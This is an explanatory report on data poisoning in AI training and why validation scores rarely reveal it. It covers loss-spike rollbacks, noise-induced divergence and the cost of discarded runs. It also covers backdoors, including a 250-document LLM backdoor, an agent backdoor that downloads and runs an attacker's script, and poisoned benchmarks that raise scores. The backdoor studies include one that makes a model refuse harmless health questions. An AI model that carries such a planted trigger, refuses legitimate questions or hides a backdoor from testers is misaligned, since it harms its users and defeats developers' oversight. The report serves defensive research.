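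Even forecasting errors that small can hide the effect of a lot of random data. In the GPT-2 experiments by Ru and colleagues, making 20% of the training tokens random raised validation loss by about 1%, and making 5% random raised it by 0.2%. Both increases are within or close to the forecasting error, so a developer who had only the forecast could not tell whether the data or the forecast was at fault. The researchers could measure the increases because they had also trained the same model on clean data.

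Forecasts also get worse as the gap between the small models and the large one grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the models and benchmark it covers, forecasts were reliable only when the largest small model had used at least about a hundredth of the large model's computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that changing the data can change the scaling curve, so a model above the forecast might have been trained on a different mixture of text.

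A loss curve fitted to small models can miss poison that has been in the data from the start. If the developer trains the small models on random samples of the same corpus, they receive the same share of poison as the large one. The curve then predicts the loss of a poisoned model, and the large model can match it. A mismatch would appear only if the poison harmed large models more or less than the small models' results suggest. Comparing a run with its earlier checkpoints can reveal a sudden fall in accuracy, but poison spread evenly through the data may only make the model improve more slowly from the beginning.

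Small models are more useful for comparing sources of data. A developer can train one set of models with a certain source and another set without it, using several seeds for each. This applies the 2008 spam test to whole collections instead of single messages. The result may not hold at full size. When Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, they were right 77% of the time on an average of 30 benchmarks, and 84% of the time with bits per byte.

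A developer does not need statistics to notice a catastrophic drop in accuracy, such as a new flagship model doing worse than its smaller predecessor on most tests. Without a baseline for comparison, a loss of a point or two is harder to recognise as damage, because the developer may attribute it to an imperfect forecast, a weaker data mixture or a poor choice of settings.

### What the held-out data must be like

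A large test set and a good baseline are of little use if the held-out data is itself poisoned. Suppose a developer splits a collection of labelled images at random, and 3% of the validation images carry false labels planted by an attacker. A clean model gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right but is marked wrong on every poisoned one, because it gives the true label. Its score is 0.97 × 90% = 87.3%. A poisoned model gets only 88% of the correctly labelled images right but reproduces every false label, so it scores 0.97 × 88% + 3% = 88.4%. The poisoned model therefore scores about one point higher, although its real accuracy is two points lower.

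The held-out data must also resemble the inputs users will give the model. In the spam experiment, testing on the validation mail could show that the filter had become worse at classifying ordinary mail, but not that it would misclassify a bid nobody had yet sent.

Finally, the attacker must not be able to influence the test or train the model for it. Someone who knows the questions could put the correct answers in the poisoned data, keeping the score high while damaging everything else the model does. This is a particular risk with public benchmarks. A developer can reduce it by writing some private tests, having trusted people check the answers, and keeping the tests away from the systems that collect training data.

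### Damage that appears only under noise

An attacker can also try to cause broad damage that ordinary validation inputs do not reveal. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024; published by the AAAI conference in March 2026) describes an attack designed to leave an image classifier accurate on clean pictures but fragile when fog, poor light or an adversary changes them slightly. This attack is the strongest counterexample to the claim that broad damage must show up in validation.

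The attack works on the shape of the loss around each training image. For a small change h to an image x, the loss is approximately

loss(x + h) ≈ loss(x) + g·h + ½ hᵀHh

Here g is the slope of the loss at x, and H, the Hessian matrix, describes its curvature. Validation on clean images measures only loss(x). If the attacker keeps loss(x) low and makes the curvature large, the model performs well on the original image, but a small change to that image can sharply increase the loss.

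He and colleagues make the poison by alternating between two steps. They train a network on both the original images and slightly altered copies. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the alterations to keep its loss low while increasing the curvature. In the main experiments, no pixel value changes by more than 3 on a scale of 255, so people can hardly see the difference. The attacker needs the whole training set but not the victim's network. Alterations made with VGG16 also weakened other networks.

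The results match the aim best on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A ResNet-18 had a validation accuracy of 72% with or without the poison, but the poison reduced the change needed to fool it from 0.28% of the image's size to 0.09%, as measured by DeepFool, a method that searches for the smallest such change.

On CIFAR-10, the attack was much easier to notice. VGG16's accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 75%, more than ten times the minimum detectable drop for 10,000 images. Two other networks lost 5 points each. The tests with random noise also used CIFAR-10:

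| Network | Clean training, normal images | Poisoned, normal images | Clean training, Gaussian noise | Poisoned, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

The clearest evidence of fragility under random noise comes from networks in which a tester would already have noticed a problem from the ordinary validation scores. He and colleagues describe clean and poisoned accuracy as almost the same, but their figures support that only for TinyImageNet.

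The main experiments poisoned every training image. When the attacker altered only 20% of CIFAR-10, VGG16 kept 88% accuracy and its robustness hardly suffered, even improving on two of the three measures. At 40%, accuracy was 87% and robustness had clearly fallen on all three measures. An outsider could not poison that large a share of a web-scale corpus. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and the method depends on tiny changes to pixels. Text does not allow changes that small, since changing even one word is visible and can alter the meaning.

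A robustness test would probably catch the attack in the settings He and colleagues tested. Under Gaussian noise, VGG16 scored 35 points lower when trained on poisoned data than when trained on clean data. A developer could detect that difference with about 50 noisy images and a clean network for comparison. Without the clean network, a low score would be harder to interpret, because clean networks also vary under the same noise: ResNet-18 scored 60% and VGG16 scored 80%.

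Some measures of robustness also vary widely between clean runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which counts the inputs for which a program can prove that no small change will alter the model's answer. Its standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary accuracy in an earlier study of image classifiers. Accuracy under random noise may vary much less, but a developer should check its variation across several clean runs before treating a low score as a sign of poisoning.

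## What happens after the alarm: diagnosis, rollback and discarded runs

A developer can always decline to release a model that scores badly. The third premise is that the developer can also discard or repair the damaged run and still end up with a sound model. To do that, the developer needs a saved state from before the damage, some idea of what caused it, and the money to repeat the lost training.

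### Rolling back a run

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters. Sometimes the training loss suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. They usually stop the run, return to a checkpoint from before the spike, skip or replace the next batches if they look suspicious, and resume. While training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, engineers saw about 20 spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), they went back to about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

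*K2-Horizon* (2026) records a newer run in detail. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained an open model with 375 billion parameters on 15.1 trillion tokens, saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the latest training losses. If ten in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The run went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The longest of these rollbacks undid 4,217 steps, a little under 1% of the run. The team counted 376 spikes, 222 of them in stretches of training that it later discarded.

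The cause of a spike can be hard to find. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, for example, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far, which suggests a bad batch. But after a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. If the batches were the same each time, the data alone cannot have caused the spike, and the state of the model mattered too.

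Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, using small models trained at deliberately high learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. When they skipped the batches that set off spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes appeared later. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found sudden jumps in the gradients even with a carefully cleaned dataset, though fewer than with a less clean one.

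Many alarms need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a language model for biology, compares validation loss before and after each prominent spike and reports no meaningful damage. Benchmark scores can also dip and recover. During a later training stage of a smaller K2-Horizon model, with 3.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K. The training loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, so discarding the run at the first bad score would have thrown away a healthy model.

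Rollback works best when the damage begins at a definite point. An outsider's poison often has no such point, because developers shuffle their data, which spreads the poisoned documents throughout training. Every checkpoint then contains some of the damage, and going back 4,000 steps removes only the effect of the poison in those steps. The exception is poison in data that a developer adds late, such as a collection of mathematics for the final stage, because the checkpoint from just before that stage is free of it.

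### The Marin 32B run

*Marin 32B Spike Fixing* (2025), from the open research project Marin, describes a harder case. The training loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had spiked for tens of thousands of steps but always recovered quickly. Outsiders who saw the curve disagreed about whether the spikes mattered. The team limited the size of the gradients, then limited or skipped unusually large updates, but the spikes continued. After one around step 80,000, the loss settled at a higher level than before.

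Skipping the offending step did not help. Rebuilding the optimiser's internal records steadied the run for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned, and a different optimiser failed too. The team then kept the parameters from step 80,000, added QK-Norm and continued training. QK-Norm rescales the numbers a transformer compares to set how strongly each token draws on the others. The loss caught up within about 10 billion tokens, a tiny addition to the 2.7 trillion already processed, and the spikes disappeared. In its later *Marin 32B Retrospective*, Marin traced the instability to attention, the part of the network that makes these comparisons.

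The successful repair is good evidence that the network's design caused the failure, but it does not fully rule out the data. Experiments with deliberately corrupted text have shown that QK-Norm also stops failures caused by bad data.

### Random text that makes training fail

Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford report those experiments in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They inserted random tokens into part of the text used to train Llama 4 and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

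How often the noisy runs diverged depended on several things:

- **Amount of noise.** With 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise and every run diverged at 70%.
- **Variety of the noise.** Random tokens drawn from a set of only five caused more failures than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. It made little difference whether the five were common or rare.
- **Placement.** Inserting noise between the original tokens was worse than overwriting them.
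- **Depth of the network.** Adding layers made failure much more likely, while making the layers wider had little effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs, or 3 out of 20, at only 5% noise.

These results help explain why Ru and colleagues saw no collapse in their GPT-2 experiments, which drew noise from the full vocabulary. They also qualify the claim that broad damage takes a lot of poison, since repetitive junk can occasionally wreck a deep model when it makes up 5% of the training data. Still, 5% of a web-scale corpus is a huge amount of text, and a filter could easily recognise documents full of the same five tokens.

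The researchers also measured the largest attention logit to distinguish bad data from a learning rate that is too high. An attention logit is the raw score a transformer computes for a pair of tokens before converting such scores into attention weights. At step 1,000, the runs that later failed because of a high learning rate all had a maximum above about 4,000. Failures from noise appeared once the maximum passed about 1,800, and no noisy run reached 4,000. The parameters also grew larger with a higher learning rate but not with more noise.

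A developer whose failed run peaks at 2,500 therefore has some reason to inspect the data. The exact thresholds may not carry over to another training set-up, because an earlier study put the learning-rate threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000. The developer can use the test to distinguish noise from a bad setting, but not to determine whether someone planted the noise deliberately, because the web also contains plenty of innocent random strings, such as the hash codes in software change logs.

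QK-Norm eliminated every divergence in these experiments, even at 70% noise. This helps a developer finish the run, but it also removes the warning that a divergence would have given and leaves the bad data in place. Among the runs without QK-Norm that did not diverge, those with more noise still had a higher loss on clean text. The researchers recommend cleaning the data first and using QK-Norm when cleaning is not feasible.

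### Telling poison from other faults

Many ordinary faults can lower a score or raise the loss. A chip can return wrong results without reporting an error, and a bug can shuffle the data badly or mark correct answers wrong. The loss can also rise without any fault when the data mixture changes. When the K2-Horizon team switched its largest model to a new mixture, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, partly because the new text was different.

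A developer can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected fault | Trial | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware | Repeat the same steps on other machines | The problem disappears |
| Faulty test | Change the prompt format or the scoring software | The score recovers |
| Unstable training | Lower the learning rate and keep the data | The loss stays steady |
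| Bad data | Replace the suspected data and keep everything else | The score recovers |

None of these trials is conclusive. A lower learning rate, for instance, might also help a model cope with bad data. Even a clear result in the last row doesn't show whether the cause was poison or a careless mistake. To determine that, someone has to read the documents and find out where they came from.

Rounding errors can cause a training run to fail late, when it is especially tempting to blame recent data. Chen and colleagues describe runs that looked healthy for most of training and then deteriorated permanently, after using much of their computing budget. Rounding errors in the network's last layer grew rapidly before each failure. Computing that layer with more precise numbers kept the runs stable, with no change to the data.

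Marin later had a data fault that was easy to misread. In the last stage of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K under a standard prompt, but did much better with a different prompt format. The team eventually found that a file of GSM8K test questions had accidentally ended up in the training data. Leaked answers normally raise a score, but these lowered it because the model had learned the questions in one format and handled the standard one badly. Near the end of the same stage, the training loss shifted while the validation loss stayed level, and the team traced this to a poor method of shuffling the data.

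Marin returned to the checkpoint from before that stage, replaced the mathematics data, changed the shuffling and repeated 1.07 trillion tokens of training. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. Marin made both changes at once and also added some code data, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. The abandoned attempt accounted for about a seventh of all the tokens in the main training stages.

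The leak happened because the cluster still held a cached copy of the file from before Marin changed its software to exclude it. Poisoned data can survive a cleanup in the same way. Retraining on the same corpus restores the poison unless the developer finds its source and removes every copy. A shared corpus can also carry poison into several models. The K2-Horizon team trained four models on the same 22 trillion tokens, so poison in that data would have reached all four.

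### Removing one source at a time

A developer who suspects the data can train one version of the model on all of it and other versions that each leave out one source. If removing a source restores the score, that source is probably the cause. All versions should train for the same length of time, with trusted text replacing the removed source. Otherwise, a version might do worse simply because it had less to learn from.

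Suppose the full run costs $200 million and each trial uses 1% as much computation, or $2 million. Marin's abandoned final stage drew on 19 datasets. Testing that many sources one at a time would take 20 trials, including one with every source, and cost $40 million. If only one source is bad, the developer can search faster by replacing half of the sources, checking whether the score recovers, and then splitting the half that contains the bad source. That takes at most five trials plus the comparison run, or $12 million. But a small fall in score could be due to chance, because scores vary between training runs, and repeating every trial with three seeds would triple the cost of either method.

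Trials with a small model that needs a thousandth of the computation would cost $200,000 each, or $4 million for all 20. But Heineman and colleagues found that small models sometimes point to the wrong data.

The search also depends on the poison being concentrated in one source. About 97% of Marin's original training mixture came from Nemotron-CC, a collection built from Common Crawl. Leaving out a source that large would mean training a different model. The developer would have to divide Nemotron-CC by website, date or subject, but an attacker who had posted comments on thousands of unrelated sites would have left a little poison in every part.

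### What a discarded run costs

The amount of training lost depends on how far the run had got and on the last checkpoint the developer can still use:

wasted spending = cost of the full run × (progress at the alarm − progress at the last usable checkpoint)

This table applies the formula to the $200 million run, assuming that spending is even throughout and leaving out the cost of diagnosis.

| Alarm | Poison present from the start | Poison only in the last 1% of the full run |
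|---|---|---|
| 2% of the way in | $4 million | $2 million |
| Halfway | $100 million | $2 million |
| At the end | $200 million | $2 million |

Acting on an early alarm wastes little training, but early alarms are hard to get. After 2% of training, a model still scores near chance on many benchmarks, and a slight effect on its learning has had little time to build up. Validation loss is more useful at that stage if the developer has something to compare it with.

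Actual frontier runs can cost much more than $200 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, based on 246 million hours of chip time at about $2 an hour. The figure is uncertain because xAI's public statements about the run were vague. Discarding such a run after an alarm 2% of the way in would waste about $10 million. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier run in 2026 at roughly $1.5 billion, based on a scenario model rather than anyone's accounts. At that cost, the loss would be $30 million.

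The largest developers could afford to lose an entire training run and start again. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $200 million loss would equal less than two days' spending. Most research computing does not go into finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that about 10% of this went to the final training runs for its released models. Starting again would still set a developer back weeks or months against its competitors.

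These developers are most vulnerable when they decide whether to discard a training run. If accuracy collapses, they have little choice, but few would throw away months of work over a one-point shortfall.

Smaller developers are less able to afford a second training run. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 23% of it, or about $32 million across all its released models. A country that wants its own usable model would need $8 million to $14 million for computing on recent chips, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). A public project with money for only one such run may have to repair a damaged model, release it as it is or give up. Marin chose to repair its model when its run went wrong at step 80,000.

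Discarding a run is easiest for a small developer that only fine-tunes someone else's model. It can delete the result, return to the original model and train again on checked examples, often at little cost. But if the original model contains the poison, every new run will start with it, and the developer will have to switch to another model.

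## How a backdoor leaves the test score unchanged

Developers can discard or repair a damaged training run only if they notice something wrong with it. A backdoored model can fail on every input that contains the trigger and still score normally on a held-out test, because the score is an average over inputs that almost never contain the trigger.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

Let q be the share of validation inputs that contain the trigger. The fall in the overall score has two parts:

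visible drop = q · (accuracy lost on triggered inputs) + (1 − q) · (accuracy lost on clean inputs)

The second part is spillover, the damage that the poison does to inputs without the trigger. Suppose there is no spillover, one validation input in 100,000 contains the trigger, and accuracy on those inputs falls from 95% to 0. The visible drop is then

0.00001 × 95 = 0.00095 percentage points

With 10,000 test items, the smallest drop a developer can reliably detect at that accuracy is about 0.9 points, roughly 900 times the drop the backdoor causes. To detect the backdoor by comparing two models on separate test sets, the developer would need about 8 billion items in each set.

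Even that calculation assumes the trigger appears in the test at its usual rate. A test of 10,000 items would contain 0.1 triggered inputs on average, so most such tests would contain none. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, q is zero, and adding more ordinary questions does not help.

Validation loss is hardly more useful than the test score. If triggered text made up 0.001% of the held-out text and the loss on it rose by 5, an enormous increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.00005. Poisoned documents in the held-out text would lower the loss, because a backdoored model predicts them better than a clean model would. There are also unlikely to be any. If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents and the developer holds out 0.1% of it, the expected number of poisoned documents in the held-out part is 0.25.

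The best trigger for an attacker is rare in tests but common in the inputs of the people under attack. For example, the name of a company's internal tool may be missing from every public benchmark and still appear in half the requests that the company's programmers send.

A tester could try to guess the trigger, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word phrases. Some researchers instead build tools that search a model's weights for traces of a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor such tools must detect. A small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the prompt starts with a certain phrase. The backdoor works on nearly every prompt with the trigger, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

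### Sunglasses that fool a face recogniser

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is an early demonstration of a backdoor. It describes a company that uses face recognition to control its doors. A dishonest member of the team that collects the training pictures adds some showing various people in a particular pair of sunglasses, all labelled as the same employee. After training, the system should take anyone wearing those sunglasses for that employee.

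The collection held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The poisoned networks scored between 97.50% and 98.00% on clean test images, compared with 97.83% for a network without poison. The test set had ten images of each person, or 12,830 in all, so the smallest detectable drop was about 0.5 points. The worst poisoned network scored 0.33 points below the clean one, which is too small a drop to detect.

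Some triggers needed more poisoned pictures than others. In a version of the attack that made the glasses faint in the training pictures, 57 pictures with large black-framed glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time under the same conditions, possibly because they cover more of the face. With 577 pictures, every pair of glasses in the experiment worked more than 90% of the time.

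Backdoors sometimes visibly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. In another version, Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon image into whole photographs. When the cartoon made up 2% of the blend, 1,154 poisoned pictures lowered clean accuracy to 95.59%, more than 2 points below the clean network. At 5%, the same number of pictures lowered it by 0.6 points. A pattern of random dots at 20% lowered it by 0.1 points. Poisoned pictures with a very faint trigger look almost exactly like ordinary faces with wrong labels, so the network probably has trouble learning the exception without changing its other answers. An attacker who hides the trigger better in the training data may therefore lower the test score more.

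Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out this trade-off exactly for a very simple model, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts a share π of one class by a trigger of strength α and gives those points the wrong label. For small π, the poison moves the boundary between the classes so that one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. The overall loss of accuracy is therefore proportional to π², so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the loss.

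With less poison, the attacker needs a stronger trigger. If the model is linear, the trigger strength α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2), where π is the amount of poison, so cutting the poison a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. In tests on three sets of small images, Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for networks that learn their own features.

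Language models do not follow the π² rule so neatly, as the fractional exponents that Halder and colleagues measured on clean text show.

### About 250 documents for models of very different sizes

Larger models usually train on more text, so researchers long expected attackers to need more poison for them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a test of that expectation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The team trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some models of each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double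 the amount of text set by that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into the training data and ran each setting with three random seeds.

The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

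If a prompt contains the trigger, a model backdoored to break down is as useless to the user as one ruined by indiscriminate poisoning. An attacker can therefore deny service to certain people, or at a certain moment, without lowering the model's average score.

A backdoor may need so few poisoned examples because clean data does little to counteract it. In gradient cancelling, the poison had to outweigh clean examples that trained the network towards correct answers. Clean text that never contains the trigger gives the model little information about what should follow it, so a corpus 20 times as large adds few corrections. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for some of the dilution.

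The team also took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The researchers then compared benchmark scores before and after training a nearly finished version of the same model on a few batches of poisoned data. The scores differed by at most 0.6 points on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a test of logical reasoning, the poisoned model scored 1 point lower. Phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch too, though less often after more clean training. A tester who tried such a phrase might notice the switch, but the benchmarks didn't contain any.

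Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

In one of the fine-tuning tests, a Llama model scored 95% on 100 easy science questions before fine-tuning and 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%, so a developer who compared only the poisoned model's scores before and after fine-tuning might be misled into blaming the poison for the 20-point fall. The researchers attribute part of the decline to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data.

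The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant only for a given behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The training loss showed no sign of the backdoor, although too much poison relative to clean data made the behaviour appear without its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that far fewer examples are needed for adapters, which are small sets of weights that developers add to a finished model and train separately. Installing a backdoor reliably took 23 poisoned examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

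A backdoor from pretraining must also survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and the 250-document study did not show that it would. When the team fine-tuned its poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. But those examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know what the attacker had planted could not choose examples so well.

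### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour could survive later training. They examined whether poisoning only the pretraining text could make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, run a command chosen by an attacker. They used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models, to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then turned each model into an agent in three stages, all with clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

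The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a backdoor planted years earlier could serve a new purpose without further changes to the model.

One of the two triggers was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other consisted of ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name. Those paths already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to deliver the trigger. They are also very rare in a general test but common at the target.

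Hu and colleagues tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts, running the agent 32 times on each. The table shows how often the final agents produced the planted command, averaged over three training runs. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one attempt worked. The "single" columns show the success rate per attempt.

| Parameters | Ordinary paths, any of 32 | Ordinary paths, single | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single |
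|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The higher figures apply to an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rare string barely works even on the largest model. Its successes were also concentrated on a few prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

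The results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the middle model. With ordinary paths, its any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Ordinary tests revealed neither the backdoor nor any damage to the models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%. On 300 command-line tasks at the end of training, the poisoned models got the first part of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. A test with 300 tasks could miss a difference of several points.

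The fully trained agents never wrote the planted command on those 300 tasks. They wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Agents trained without poisoned data never wrote it, with or without a trigger.

Testing the model right after pretraining would have understated the backdoor's strength. With ordinary paths, the any-of-32 rate for the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% at that point, then rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean example answers. Hu and colleagues explain that the early rate was low because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives its requests. The two later stages of clean training barely changed the rate.

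The main limit on the attack is the amount of poison it needs. Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus takes about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues found a success rate of zero in every configuration they tried. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, a single 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in at least one of 32 attempts. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, so the differences at these levels are mostly noise. Graf and colleagues' estimate for comment sections implies that an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to deliver 500,000 documents.

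Nobody yet knows whether this behaviour requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need the same 500,000 documents (0.001%) if the number is fixed, but 50 million if the share is fixed at 0.1%. The success rate rose with model size in these experiments, which favours the attacker, but the largest model was tiny by commercial standards. The study also tested only a fixed command. A coding assistant that writes a different, well-disguised security hole into each program may be much harder to produce.

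### Once the trigger is known

A tester who knows the trigger needs only a small test. If accuracy on triggered inputs has fallen to zero, ten such inputs are enough to reveal the drop. Even with the rare string, which succeeds only 1.8% of the time, trying the trigger once in each of about 165 different prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the planted command.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot hide a trigger the way cryptography hides a secret key. The attacker teaches the model to recognise triggers by supplying labelled examples with and without them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises the same triggers.

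The proof assumes the defender has those examples, but in practice they are hard to get. Access to the model's weights does not supply them. Kaneko notes that they usually come from red teams, who attack a model to test it, or from investigations after an incident. By the time of an investigation, the backdoor has already been used.

The proof also covers only attackers who act through the labels of the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer could insert a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by querying the model, because the model's answers are indistinguishable from those of an honestly trained one. This method requires control over the training procedure, which someone who posts text on the web does not have.

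### Poison that raises the score

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that plant a backdoor and raise the model's benchmark score instead of leaving it unchanged. Developers often choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores, so if an attacker publishes a dataset that raises a well-known score, they have a reason to download it and train on it. The attacker then no longer has to get poisoned data through a web crawler.

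Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, on three tasks. The backdoor for MMLU questions made the model choose option A when the answer options had a certain format. The one for judging the sentiment of tweets made it label texts about AI as negative, and the one for answering harmless questions that sound risky made it refuse harmless questions on two health topics. They fine-tuned each model on each task in five situations, and the score rose in all 30 configurations.

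| What the attacker supplies | What the developer does | Gain in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains on it and uses an untouched benchmark | 2.3 to 37.3 | 92 to 100% |
| A benchmark | Trains on its test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87 to 100% |
| A benchmark | Trains on rewritten test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94 to 100% |
| A benchmark | Trains on rewritten questions after removing near-copies | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90 to 100% |
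| Training data and a benchmark | Trains on the first and tests on the second | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82 to 100% |

The gains arise in different ways. In the first row, most of the training data is genuine and useful, and the poison comes along with it:

observed gain = gain from the genuine examples − cost of the poison

If the genuine examples add 20 points and the poison removes 1, the developer sees a gain of 19 and is satisfied with the dataset. In this situation, the gain shrank as Wu and colleagues added more poison, so a model trained on a clean version of the data would probably have scored higher, but the developer has no clean version to compare with.

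In the next three rows, the developer trains on the test questions or on material derived from them, which inflates scores even without an attacker. On MMLU and the tweets, the benchmark also contains poisoned items whose official answers match the planted behaviour, so the backdoor raises the score. In the last row, the training data and the benchmark share a hidden hint, because the wording of the instruction depends on the correct answer. Models that learned the hint scored over 99% on MMLU and the tweets.

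A private test written by the developer would expose most of the inflated scores in the last four rows. It would help less in the first row, where the benchmark is sound and the improvement is real. It would not reveal any of the backdoors unless it happened to contain their triggers.

The baseline for MMLU and the tweets was the same model before any extra fine-tuning, while the baseline for the risky-sounding questions was a model fine-tuned on general examples alone. Much of each gain therefore comes from training on relevant material, which any similar dataset might provide, so the size of the gains reveals little about the poison itself.

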